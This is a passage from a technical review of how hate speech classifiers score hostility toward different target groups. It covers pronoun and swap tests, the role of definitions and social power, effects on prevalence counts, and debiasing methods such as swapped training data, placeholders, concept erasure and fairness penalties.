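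Alorainy and colleagues combined pronouns with verbs, nouns and grammatical relations, converted each tweet into an embedding with Doc2Vec, which predates LLMs, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.93 for hate based on religion, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. Its scores are probably too high, because the researchers added features from the hateful tweets in their evaluation data to the word list before they split the data for testing. Information about the correct labels may therefore have leaked into the embeddings. The results also don't show how much the pronouns contributed on their own.

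### "You", "they" and the rest of the thread

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) changed only the pronouns in news comments, from "you" to "they" or the reverse. They asked prompted classifiers whether the comments were toxic, a broader question than whether they were hateful. The table shows how often Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the comments. Harmless comments are those that fewer than 20% of human raters called toxic.

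| Comments | Change | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies, two or more levels down | "You" to "they" | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| Harmless opening comments | "You" to "they" | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| Toxic comments | "You" to "they" | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Harmless replies, two or more levels down | "They" to "you" | 9.8% | 14.6% |
| Harmless opening comments | "They" to "you" | 17.0% | 22.1% |

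The two bare pronouns are therefore not interchangeable in a test. "You" made Haiku more likely to flag a comment even when hardly any human rater objected to it.

The effect was smaller for hate speech. When Yue and Vance used Haiku to flag hate speech in online conversations, it flagged non-hateful comments containing "you" more often than those without it, by 2.9 percentage points on Reddit and 5.9 on Gab. Adding "you" to news comments changed the flag rates of seven conventional classifiers, including a hate speech model, by −0.6 to +2.7 points. Yue and Vance did not test a classifier head on frozen embeddings.

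Seeing the conversation around a comment can make annotators more or less likely to label it as abusive. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an experiment in which showing annotators the page title and previous comment changed 5% of the labels on 250 Wikipedia comments, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In another, annotators labeled 10% of 8,000 tweets abusive when they saw all the earlier messages, compared with 18% when they didn't. Those tweets came from the Founta collection, so some of the labels used to train the Founta encoder might have been different if its annotators had seen the conversations.

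Classifiers may use the thread differently from human annotators. In the news comments, toxicity fell slightly with each level of replies according to human labels but rose according to Haiku's, partly because deeper replies contain "you" more often. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level. Telling it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself also increased the error.

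*Context Matters* (2025) gives the classifier information about the person a reply targets, and *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives it LLM-generated background on the post. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* labels agreement as well as hate, which could help with a reply such as "So true" under a hateful post.

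The simplest method for an embedding-based classifier is to embed the earlier comment and the reply as one text. Attention could then add information about "Muslims" to the vector for "they". But with mean pooling, a five-token reply after a 45-token comment supplies a tenth of the vectors in the average, so the earlier comment could largely determine the score. The classifier might then flag a polite reply to a hateful post.

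### A test that compares "they" with named groups

A small experiment could measure how an embedding-based classifier handles unnamed targets. It would use 30 hostile and 30 harmless predicates that make sense for any group of people, such as "are stupid" and "live next door". The tester would combine each predicate with 16 subjects: ten protected groups, including majorities such as white people and men; three unprotected groups, such as chess players; and the unnamed targets "those people", "they" and "you". This would produce 960 sentences.

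The tester would compare logits and bootstrap over whole predicates.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Hostile sentences with "they" score about the same as those about unprotected groups, and below those about every protected group | The score depends on a protected target, as HateCheck's definition requires, but the classifier may miss coded hate |
| Hostile sentences with "they" score as high as those about protected groups | The classifier responds to hostility in general and is likely to flag ordinary abuse |
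| Hostile sentences with "they" score higher than those about one protected group, such as women | Naming that group lowers the score, which a definition that protects the group cannot justify |
| Harmless sentences score higher with a group name than with "they" | The name itself raises the score and may cause false positives |

A second part would add context. The tester would place each "they" sentence after "Some Muslims have moved in" or "Some chess players have moved in". Write *z*(hostile, M) for the average logit of the hostile replies after the comment about Muslims, and C for chess players. The useful quantity is:

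*R* = [*z*(hostile, M) − *z*(hostile, C)] − [*z*(harmless, M) − *z*(harmless, C)]

If the classifier connects "they" with the group, hostile replies should score higher after the comment about Muslims and harmless replies should score about the same, so *R* should be positive. If scores for both kinds of reply rise equally, *R* is zero and the classifier is reacting to the word "Muslims" wherever it appears. Repeating this with the other protected groups would measure target sensitivity in replies that never name the target.

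The only comparable published scores are from Cheremetiev and colleagues' NV-Embed classifier, which scored "They are stupid" at 0.41. That is about 0.5 logits below its score for the same sentence about white people and 1.2 logits below its score for the one about Jews. This pattern is closest to the first result in the table, but the scores cover only one predicate and include neither women nor an unprotected group.

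## What an unequal score proves

When a target swap changes a score, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier is biased. The argument has three steps:

1. The two sentences differ only in the group they name.
2. The choice of group makes no difference to how hateful the sentence is.
3. The classifier should therefore give both sentences the same score, and any gap between them is bias.

Unequal scores are hardest to defend when the sentences are harmless. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* reports that a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. "Some people are Muslim" scored 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.04. None of these sentences is toxic under any reasonable definition, so the high scores are errors.

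Even swapping one word can change more than the target group. Writers usually leave some groups unnamed, such as white people, so naming them makes a sentence more unusual. Kohankhaki and colleagues found similar irregularities for gender and sexuality in their sentiment tests. A score gap caused by unusual wording is still an error, but it doesn't show that the classifier applies a stricter standard to hostility toward the group.

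Most objections concern the assumption that the choice of group makes no difference to how hateful a sentence is.

### Sentences that change meaning with the target

An asymmetric counterfactual is a swapped pair that should not get equal scores. Usually the predicate refers to a stereotype or a history that concerns only one of the groups. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old argument for keeping women out of public life, while "Men belong in the kitchen" sounds like a joke about that argument. Yoder and colleagues found that "oven" and "gas" were among the words most typical of hate against Jews. A joke that uses these words to refer to the Holocaust loses that reference when the target is changed to Christians. Harmless text can be asymmetric too, since changing "black power" to "white power" can make a comment toxic.

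Pairs like these should get different scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* gives some idea of how often this matters. The researchers compared their original classifier with a version trained to give swapped sentences nearly equal scores. The new version missed 83 toxic comments the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 toxic comments the original had missed, none of which had one. The 27 cases rest on one person's judgment and come only from comments on which the two versions disagreed, so they don't show how common asymmetry is among toxic comments in general.

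The original classifier's gaps fit the same explanation. In short real comments, swapping the group changed the score by an average of 0.241 if the comment was toxic and 0.140 if it was not. In templates designed so that the group should make no difference, the average change was smaller for toxic sentences (0.061) than for harmless ones (0.180). Swaps in real toxic comments may produce larger gaps partly because they change the meaning. However, real comments are also worded differently from templates and may score closer to the middle of the scale, where gaps are largest.

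Testers can avoid most of this problem by choosing predicates such as "are disgusting", which don't refer to any one group's history. In HateCheck's shared templates, annotators following a written definition labelled the hostile sentences hateful for all seven target groups. They may still have thought some versions worse than others, which could justify a score of 0.95 for one group and 0.85 for another, but not classifying any version as non-hateful.

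### Definitions and platform rules that separate groups

A gap can also follow from the definition of hate speech. OpenAI's service, for example, should score hostility toward Muslims differently from hostility toward chess players. Laws also differ in which groups they protect. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) points out that Belgian criminal law treats language as a basis for protection and Dutch law does not. A system that helps enforce the law should therefore score an attack on French speakers differently in the two countries.

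*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations in Hate Speech* (Bunovska, 2026) compares several current definitions. The table shows how Bunovska and two other annotators interpreted four of them. "Dominant groups" here means groups such as white people and men.

| Definition | Race and religion | Gender, sexual orientation and disability | Dominant groups |
|---|---|---|---|
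| Bulgarian law | Protected | Not protected | Not mentioned |
| Croatian law | Protected | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Meta's policy | Protected | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Reddit's policy | Protected | Protected | Excluded |

By the Bulgarian definition, "Muslims are disgusting" is hate speech and "Women are disgusting" is not. By the other three, both are.

A rule can also make an exception for a particular insult. In January 2025, Meta began allowing claims that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, but still prohibited such insults based on other protected characteristics. A classifier that followed this rule would flag "Muslims are mentally ill" but not "Gay people are mentally ill". According to Bunovska's 2026 analysis, Meta still protects gender and sexual orientation, so the exception should not lower the score for "Gay people are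 disgusting". In a swap test, the exception would appear as an interaction between the group and one kind of predicate, not as an offset that lowers every score for gay people.

A classifier may not follow the definition it is given. Bunovska tested two small LLMs, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 3,634 sentences from an extended version of HateCheck that includes hostility toward men and white people. The models classified every sentence with and without each definition in the prompt, and Bunovska relabeled the sentences to match each definition. Adding Reddit's definition lowered Flan-T5's false positive rate from 54% to 39% and Qwen's from 74% to 68%. Adding the Bulgarian definition lowered the rates from 66% to 54% and from 82% to 77%. These false positives include harmless sentences as well as hostility toward groups that the definition leaves out. Both models are far smaller than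 current LLMs, which may follow definitions more closely.

The definition of hate speech can explain a gap only between groups that it treats differently. OpenAI's definition covers both religion and gender, so it cannot explain a gap between Muslims and women. Wang and Song found that the gap for women may remain even when the definition lists sex.

### Social power

Some definitions also depend on a group's position in society. *Hate Speech Criteria* describes a dominant group as one whose members have social advantages, carry no stigma and generally benefit from how institutions work. According to the paper, a definition can treat hostility toward dominant groups like any other hostility, leave it out, or include it only under stricter conditions, such as covering calls for violence but not discrimination.

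The case for considering power is that the same words can do more harm to a group that has less power. Yoder and colleagues summarize theorists who argue that hate against a marginalized group recalls past violence and oppression, and so carries a threat that hate against a dominant group does not. By this reasoning, "Black people are disgusting" and "White people are disgusting" are an asymmetric pair, and so are most other pairs of hostile sentences about the two groups.

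One objection is that both sentences express contempt for people because of their race, which many definitions count as hate speech. Dutch law, for instance, doesn't distinguish between dominant groups and others. A practical objection is that a group's name is a poor guide to how much power the people under attack have. Yoder and colleagues found that "redneck" and "trash" were typical of hate against white people, and these words mainly target poor white people. The Ku Klux Klan has targeted Catholics, although they belong to a historically dominant religion in the United States.

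Platforms have acted on the argument about power. In a 2020 article cited by Yoder and colleagues, the Washington Post reported that Facebook planned to police anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-white comments. This was a change in enforcement, which can differ between groups even if the written rule and the classifier's scores do not. For example, a platform could set a lower score threshold for posts about one group. The article is not evidence of Facebook's current priorities. Bunovska found no separate treatment of dominant groups in Meta's written policy, but a company doesn't have to disclose its enforcement priorities in a written policy.

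Social power could account for some of the gaps between minorities and majorities, such as the higher scores for Black people than for white people in Rozado's test of OpenAI's service. It cannot account for the low scores for women and disabled people in all five systems that Jin and colleagues tested. Neither group is dominant, so a definition based on power should protect both. None of these definitions ranks marginalized groups against one another, so they give no reason to score sentences about women lower than sentences about Muslims, even if women have more power. A difference in degree of power is also a much less plausible explanation for the low scores for disabled people.

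Some evidence also suggests that LLMs don't apply a clear concept of social power by default. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Xiong (2026) tested Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4 without giving them a definition of hate speech. The models classified texts as hateful or not and then assessed them against the separate parts of *Hate Speech Criteria*. Both were accurate at detecting hate speech and good at identifying the target group, but they failed on dominance. They labeled almost all hostile speech as "dominating", apparently because they applied the term to the speech and not to the target's place in society.

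This makes it less likely that these models lower their scores for majority groups by applying an explicit rule about power. Ideas about power could still influence the scores indirectly. Text about racism usually presents hostility toward Black people as more serious than hostility toward white people, and a model can learn that pattern without being able to apply the term "dominance". An embedding-based classifier is never given a question about dominance, and its head can learn only from differences in the embeddings and the labels.

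### How people judge the same statement about different groups

If people themselves judge a statement more harshly when it targets certain groups, a classifier trained on human labels may be reproducing their standard. *What Makes College Students Support Disciplinary Action for Objectionable Speech?*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes three survey experiments that tested this with 3,065 US college students. In one experiment, students said whether they would support a campus rule against offensive public statements about a group. In the other two, they read about a professor or a student who had made an objectionable statement. The researchers chose the target at random from Black, Jewish, Muslim, transgender and white people, much as a swap test changes the group named in a sentence.

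The abstract of *Expression at the Edge* reports that students supported harsher punishment when the target was a minority. According to The College Fix's *Students back harsher sanctions for hate speech targeting minority groups*, they were 33 percent more likely to favor suspending or firing a professor if the statement was about Black people than if it was about white people, and 23 percent more likely if it was about Jewish, Muslim or transgender people. The article doesn't specify whether these are relative differences or percentage points. If, for example, 30 percent of students favored punishment when the target was white, a relative increase of 33 percent would bring the share to 40 percent, while an increase of 33 points would bring it to 63 percent.

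PsyPost's *College students favor free speech restrictions that protect marginalized groups* reports a similar pattern for the proposed campus rule. Students supported it more when it protected Jewish or Muslim people than when it protected white people, and about as much as when it protected Black or transgender people.

These results fit the higher scores that many classifiers give to hostility toward minorities. But the students were judging whether to punish someone, not whether a statement was hateful. It is unclear whether they also considered the statements about Black people more harmful, because The College Fix reports both that they did and that they did not. The classifiers give lower scores to hostility toward women and disabled people, but the study left out both groups, so it cannot show whether people also judge that hostility less harshly.

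The target matters outside universities as well. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Kosmidis and Theocharis ran two experiments with 5,130 and 3,734 participants. Both the severity of a post and its target affected what participants wanted platforms to do, although demand for moderation was limited overall. Severity had a very large effect in a study of people in Germany and the United States described by the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs. Compared with moderately discriminatory posts, participants were 55 percentage points more likely to recommend sanctions for extremely violent posts and 34 points more likely to recommend them for extreme insults.

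Human standards also depend on who is judging. University of Mannheim's *Online hate speech* describes research in which people were more tolerant of hate speech from their own ideological group than from others. A classifier trained on human labels therefore reproduces its annotators' standard, and a different group might have labeled the same posts differently. Even if most people agreed on a standard, that would explain the gap in the classifier's scores but would not show that the gap is fair.

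### Shortcut, annotators' standards or policy

A score gap between two hostile sentences has three main possible explanations. The classifier may have learned a shortcut from imbalanced training labels, treating the group name itself as a sign of hate. It may have copied annotators who judged the same words differently depending on the target. Or it may be following a policy its developers intended. Scores of 0.68 for "Muslims are stupid" and 0.53 for "White people are stupid" are compatible with all three explanations, but each explanation predicts different results in other tests.

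| Test | Learned shortcut | Copied annotators' standard | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the groups into harmless sentences | The gap often remains | The gap remains only if annotators also judge these sentences differently | The gap disappears |
| Use another name for the same group | The score may change considerably | The score changes only if annotators react differently to the name | The score stays about the same, unless the new name is a slur |
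| Ask the original annotators to label swapped sentences | Their labels show little or no gap | Their labels show a similar gap | Their labels show a gap if they followed the policy |
| Compare the gap with the written rule | The gap may contradict the rule | The gap may contradict the rule | The gap matches the rule and changes when developers retrain for a new one |

In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) checked whether hate speech classifiers followed the written definitions of hate speech in their datasets. They fine-tuned two encoders, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each of six datasets, then tested the resulting classifiers on HateCheck sentences and on added sentences about men and white people.

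DynaHate's definition of hate speech excludes hostility toward dominant groups, but the classifiers trained on it flagged hostility toward white people. In the training data, 746 texts with the word "white" were hateful and 394 were not. Many of the hateful ones claimed that white people are superior, so the hate in them was presumably aimed at other groups. The classifiers had probably learned to treat the word "white" as a sign of hate.

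The same classifiers followed the definition in not flagging hostility toward men, but this does not prove that they had learned it. Of the 376 training texts with the word "man", 202 were not hateful, and texts with "men" were about evenly divided. Both words were therefore weaker signs of hate than "white", and that difference alone could have produced the correct result.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus shows the opposite mismatch. Its definition includes dominant groups, but classifiers trained on it missed hostility toward men. Of the 528 training texts that mention men, 120 (23%) were hateful. That is close to the share in the whole corpus, so the word "men" alone was not a strong sign that a text was harmless. The labels were inconsistent, however. One text that called men trash was labeled hateful and two others were not. Annotators also rated hate against dominant groups as less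 severe on average. Together, these patterns suggest that the classifiers partly learned their leniency from the annotators. But the classifiers also missed much of the hate against other groups, so the weakness was not specific to men. Yang trained an embedding-based classifier on the same corpus, and its head could have learned the same leniency.

An intended policy is the least likely explanation for an unequal score when the targets are women, because most platforms and datasets define hate speech in a way that protects them. It is harder to tell whether the classifier copied its annotators' standard or relied on a shortcut. The annotators may have treated insults to women as personal quarrels, or the training data may have contained too little hate against women for the classifier to recognize it.

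The most direct way to separate the two is to ask people like the original annotators to label swapped sentences. Each person should see only one version of a template, since people who see both may give matching answers to appear consistent. If *h*(A) is the share of people who label the version about group A hateful, converted to a logit, then the part of the classifier's gap that their judgments do not explain is:

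unexplained gap = [*z*(A) − *z*(B)] − [*h*(A) − *h*(B)]

Suppose that 80% of people labeled "Muslims are stupid" hateful and 75% labeled "White people are stupid" hateful. The gap between the human labels would be 0.29 logits. Cheremetiev and colleagues' classifier had a gap of 0.63 logits for this pair, so the human gap would leave a little over half of the classifier's gap unexplained. Subtracting one gap from the other makes sense only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of people would label a sentence hateful if it scored 0.7.

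### What unequal recall does to counts

The cause of a gap matters less to someone who uses a classifier to count hateful posts. Comparing counts between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the probability of a flag depends on how hateful a post is and not on which group it targets:

P(flag | hatefulness, group) = P(flag | hatefulness)

"Hatefulness" depends on the definition of hate speech. If a definition covers Muslims but not chess players, a gap between their scores doesn't violate invariance, because the two sentences aren't equally hateful. A gap between the scores for women and Muslims does violate it if the definition covers both groups and the predicate is equally hateful about either. Wang and Song warn that researchers who use such classifiers to measure how common hate is would underreport hate against women relative to other kinds.

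The error can be large. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.83 for hate against women and 0.99 for hate against Muslims. If a platform had 1,000 hateful posts against each group, the classifier would flag 830 against women and 990 against Muslims. A researcher comparing these counts would conclude that hate against Muslims was 19% more common, although the true numbers were equal. Even if there were 1,100 hateful posts against women, the classifier would flag only 913, and the researcher would still count more hate against Muslims.

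These recall figures come from texts that differ in content as well as target, so they do not prove that Llama Guard violates measurement invariance, but the counts would be wrong either way. A swap test can show whether the group name contributes to the problem, but to correct the counts, the researcher needs the recall for each group on the kind of posts being studied.

Changes over time within one group are safer to interpret. If the number of hateful posts about women rose from 1,000 to 1,500 and recall stayed at 0.83, the classifier's count would rise from 830 to 1,245, correctly showing a 50% increase. Totals across groups are less reliable. Suppose a platform had 1,500 hateful posts about Muslims and 500 about women one year, and the reverse the next. The classifier would find 1,900 the first year and 1,740 the second, an apparent drop of 8%, although the total number of hateful posts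 had not changed.

False positives can distort counts even more, because most posts are harmless. Suppose there are 100,000 posts about each group, 1,000 of them hateful, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts about women and 1% of those about Muslims. These rates are invented. The classifier would flag 929 posts about women and 1,980 about Muslims, so hate against Muslims would appear more than twice as common. A researcher who knows a group's recall *R* and false positive rate *F* can correct for both errors:

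share of posts that are hateful = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

In this example, the formula gives the correct answer of 1% for both groups, but the result is very sensitive to *F* when hate is rare. If the researcher estimated the false positive rate for Muslims at 0.5% instead of 1%, the corrected share would be about 1.5%, and hate against Muslims would again appear 50% more common than hate against women.

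## What reduces the gaps, and at what cost

Developers can try to reduce target sensitivity at any stage: in the training data, the input text, the embedding, the training of the classifier or the final score. (For a prompted classifier, they can also add a definition to the prompt, though Wang and Song found at most a modest improvement for women.)

All of these remedies face the same difficulty. A classifier must detect whether a sentence attacks a protected group, because "Muslims are disgusting" is hate speech and "Cauliflower is disgusting" is not. But it should ignore which protected group the sentence names, so that "Christians are disgusting" gets the same score as "Muslims are disgusting". The same word indicates both that the target is a protected group and which group it is, so suppressing one piece of information can damage the other. The classifier also needs the group's identity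 when a sentence relies on a stereotype, such as "Women belong in the kitchen".

### Balancing the data and adding swapped copies

Dixon and colleagues weakened the link between group names and toxic labels by adding harmless text about the affected groups. Developers can get a similar effect without finding new text by copying each training sentence, replacing the group's name and keeping the label. If every group then appears in the same hateful and harmless sentences, the name alone no longer predicts the label.

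*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* compares this method with two others. The researchers trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments and used 35 identity words for the remedies. They held back other identity words to test whether the remedies helped with those too. In this table, the first three columns of figures give the average change in score after swapping identity words in short real comments. The last two give the average difference between two groups in false positive rate and in recall.

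| Method | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Harmless comments, unfamiliar words | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| One placeholder for all groups | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Weak penalty on score gaps | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
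| Strong penalty on score gaps | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Swapped copies had little effect on the gap for harmless comments, and the gap on harmless templates grew from 0.180 to 0.226. The score for "Some people are gay" fell only from 0.98 to 0.82. A copy with the same label pushes both scores in the same direction, but training does not require them to be equal.

Bauer and colleagues found larger effects in Dutch after fine-tuning the BERTje encoder on swapped posts produced by four methods. The table shows how much BERTje's decisions varied between groups on the researchers' templates.

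| Source of swapped posts | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Average | Accuracy on real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Likelihood | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| LLM with a list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| LLM without a list | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

The gap almost disappeared for harmless templates but roughly doubled or tripled for toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise. However, the likelihood method had the smallest gap of the four methods on toxic templates, even though it produced many ungrammatical and implausible swaps.

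Another possible explanation is that the retrained classifiers flagged less text. The original caught 91% of offensive posts and correctly passed 72% of acceptable ones. The retrained classifiers caught 80% to 81% of offensive posts and passed 81% to 84% of acceptable ones. A classifier that flags almost everything treats groups alike on toxic sentences and differently on harmless ones, while one that flags less does the opposite. Retraining may therefore have shifted some of the target sensitivity from false positives to missed hate. The exception was skin color, where all four methods reduced the gap on toxic templates, from 0.31 to between 0.11 and 0.27.

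The swapped sets were 6 to 19 times as large as the original set of posts, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra data may account for some of the gain in accuracy. Copying the original post's label to the swapped version is also wrong when the swap changes the meaning. "Men belong in the kitchen" would enter the training data as hate speech because the version about women is hateful.

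### Replacing group names with one placeholder

Replacing every group name on the developer's list with the same placeholder, before the text reaches the model, eliminates the gap between those names, but the score they share can still be wrong. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61 with this method, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag both. The original classifier wrongly flagged only the first. "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 because "Christian" was not on the list.

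The placeholder also increased the average difference in recall between groups, from 0.082 to 0.114. Comments that are toxic because of the particular group they name become harder to recognize, and some groups probably receive more of these than others.

It is uncertain how much these methods reduce overall performance. All the methods in that study had nearly the same AUC, between 0.962 and 0.964. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) trained a similar network, also on Wikipedia comments, but there the placeholder lowered AUC from 0.948 to 0.904. F1 fell from 0.728 to 0.607 overall and from 0.692 to 0.528 on comments that named a group. The share of those comments that were toxic but missed rose from 5.7% to 8.1%. On templates, the placeholder made error rates exactly equal across groups.

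In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) argue that methods like this discard words that a classifier sometimes needs. They instead gave a BERT encoder inputs for whether a comment names a group and how subjective its wording is. These inputs would distinguish a factual statement such as "Men and women are segregated in mosques" from an opinion about Muslims. This improved F1 by up to 2.43% over ordinary BERT, mainly by reducing false positives. But it doesn't directly address target sensitivity, because "Muslims are stupid" and "Christians are stupid" are equally subjective.

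A frozen embedding model has never learned the meaning of a new symbol, so the placeholder should be an ordinary phrase such as "this group". The list should cover only protected groups. If it also included chess players, the classifier could no longer distinguish an attack on them from an attack on Muslims. Slurs are harder to handle because replacing one removes evidence of hostility as well as the target's identity. Developers can record the original group separately so that researchers can still count hate against each group.

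### Removing a direction from the embedding

Developers can also leave the text alone and remove information about the group from its embedding. The simplest version assumes that swapping group A for group B moves every embedding in roughly the same direction. If *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the method subtracts the part of each embedding *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*u*·*x*)*u*

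Let *d* be the difference between the embeddings of two swapped sentences. The gap between their logits is then:

*w*·*d* − (*w*·*u*)(*u*·*d*)

If *d* lies exactly along *u*, the two terms cancel and the gap is zero. If the group interacts with the predicate, the swap moves some sentences in other directions and part of the gap remains. Covering more than two groups requires removing several directions.

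*Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of this idea on static embeddings, an older kind that gives each word one vector whatever its context. Hard debiasing removes the identity component from neutral words such as "doctor" and places "he" and "she" at equal distances from them. Soft debiasing only shrinks the component. The researchers froze each set of vectors, trained a small recurrent network on top of it using SBIC's posts, and compared how often the network missed offensive posts about different groups.

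Hard debiasing tended to make classifiers miss more hate against women, Black people and Asian people relative to men and white people, while soft debiasing tended to make them miss less. Almost none of these changes were statistically significant. However, both methods significantly increased the amount of hate against women missed by one classifier, which had originally missed less hate against women than against men. The comparisons by race are imprecise because only 660 posts in the dataset targeted white people.

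Sun and colleagues also found that the classifiers produced fewer false positives but missed more hate when group names were less closely associated with neutral words. Debiasing seems to have made these classifiers, like the retrained Dutch ones, less likely to flag anything.

Newer methods, known as concept erasure, work on embeddings of whole texts. A common one, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from recovering a concept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that LEACE ignores the task the embedding is used for, and proposes a version that also preserves the embedding's covariance with the task's labels. For hate speech, this could protect information about hostility that would otherwise be removed along with information about the target group.

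The examples used to estimate a direction also matter. Suppose a developer estimates the direction for "Muslim" by comparing real comments about Muslims and Christians. If the comments about Muslims are more hostile or mention terrorism more often, the direction will include hostility and terrorism, and erasing it will remove evidence the classifier needs. Swapped sentences avoid this because they differ only in the group's name.

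Linear erasure prevents only linear classifiers from recovering the erased attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that a nonlinear classifier can often still recover it. Linear erasure could therefore be enough for a logistic regression head like Yang's but not for a two-layer head like the one Cheremetiev and colleagues used. Stronger erasure usually reduces accuracy on the main task more, although Akbari and colleagues found that the loss was smaller for embeddings from more capable language models.

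*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) comes closest to testing hate speech classifiers built on language model embeddings. Its method reshapes the embeddings of each group of texts until the groups overlap. Saillenfest used it to remove information about religion from GPT-4 embeddings of Jigsaw's online comments. A nonlinear classifier then identified the religion no better than always choosing the most common one would. This shows that such information can be removed from these embeddings, but not that removing it makes toxicity scores equal across religions.

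Saillenfest measured fairness using BERT embeddings of short biographies. Erasing gender from the embeddings reduced a measure of the recall gap between women and men from 0.164 to 0.091, but accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 70.2%.

Saillenfest also used the same method to add training data instead of erasing gender, converting 50,000 biography embeddings into approximate versions for the other gender. The recall gap fell from 0.171 to about 0.10, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to about 76%, a smaller loss than from erasing gender. This is the embedding equivalent of adding swapped sentences, and it would suit a classifier built on a frozen language model because only the head needs retraining.

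Erasure may also work less well for a group name than for broader features of a text. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports that removing a document's language or source with LEACE helped most when that feature accounted for much of the variation among embeddings. A group name may account for much of the variation among short templates, but probably not among long posts. Saillenfest warns that a model may fall back on other features associated with the erased attribute. A hate speech classifier might, for example, rely on the word "mosque" after the target group is erased. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) adds that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection. Searches turned up no study that erased target groups from LLM embeddings and then measured the score gap between hateful sentences that differ only in the group named.

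### Penalizing unequal scores during training

A more direct approach is to make unequal scores costly during training. In the method from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, each training sentence *x* has a randomly swapped version *x*′, and training minimizes:

total loss = classification loss + *λ* × sum of |*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′)|

The second term adds up the logit gaps between swapped sentences. The constant *λ* sets how much they matter compared with correct classification.

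With *λ* at 5, the gaps for familiar words nearly vanished. "Some people are gay" and the same sentence with "straight", "Jewish", "Muslim" or "Christian" all scored 0.13 or 0.14. Unlike the placeholder's scores, these are low as well as equal. But for unfamiliar words the average gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the list of names still matters. The strong penalty also widened the difference in recall between groups, partly because the classifier missed comments that were toxic only about a particular group. With *λ* at 0.05, the gaps shrank less, but both false positive rates and recall became slightly more equal across groups.

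To keep useful differences, the researchers applied the penalty only to harmless comments. With *λ* at 1, the gap for toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the vectors for different identity words so similar that the classifier could no longer distinguish the groups in toxic comments either.

That side effect cannot occur with a frozen embedding model, because its vectors don't change. For a logistic regression head, the penalty is *λ* times |*w*·(*x*(A) − *x*(B))|, so training favors weights that respond little to the swap. A penalty on harmless pairs would also reduce any group offset in hateful sentences, since the offset is the same in both. It might not remove an interaction that appears only with hostile predicates, such as the kitchen stereotype. The method is one of the easiest to try on an embedding-based classifier because it needs only pairs of embeddings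 and a modified loss.

Liu and Avci used a related penalty. They estimated how much each word contributed to the toxicity score and penalized any contribution from an identity word. The score for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while the score for "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. F1 rose from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas it had fallen with the placeholder. On templates, the false positive equality difference fell from 2.77 to 0.01. But the classifier also ignored identity words when people used them as insults, a limitation Liu and Avci acknowledge.

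### Filters for groups outside the training data

Lists of names go out of date as people begin to attack new groups. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with GetFair, which fine-tunes a BERT encoder and passes each post's embedding through a filter. A second network is trained to identify the target group from the filtered embedding, while the filter is trained to prevent it from doing so. Another network generates a separate filter for each group from the word vector of the group's name, so GetFair can produce filters for groups absent from the training data.

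Chen and colleagues tested this by leaving out two groups at a time. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each omitted group's error rates and the overall rates.

| Dataset | Groups left out of training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Muslims, white people | 73.7% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Jigsaw | Women, Black people | 77.8% | 0.1 | 5.7 |
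| Measuring Hate Speech | Religion, sexuality | 71.1% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
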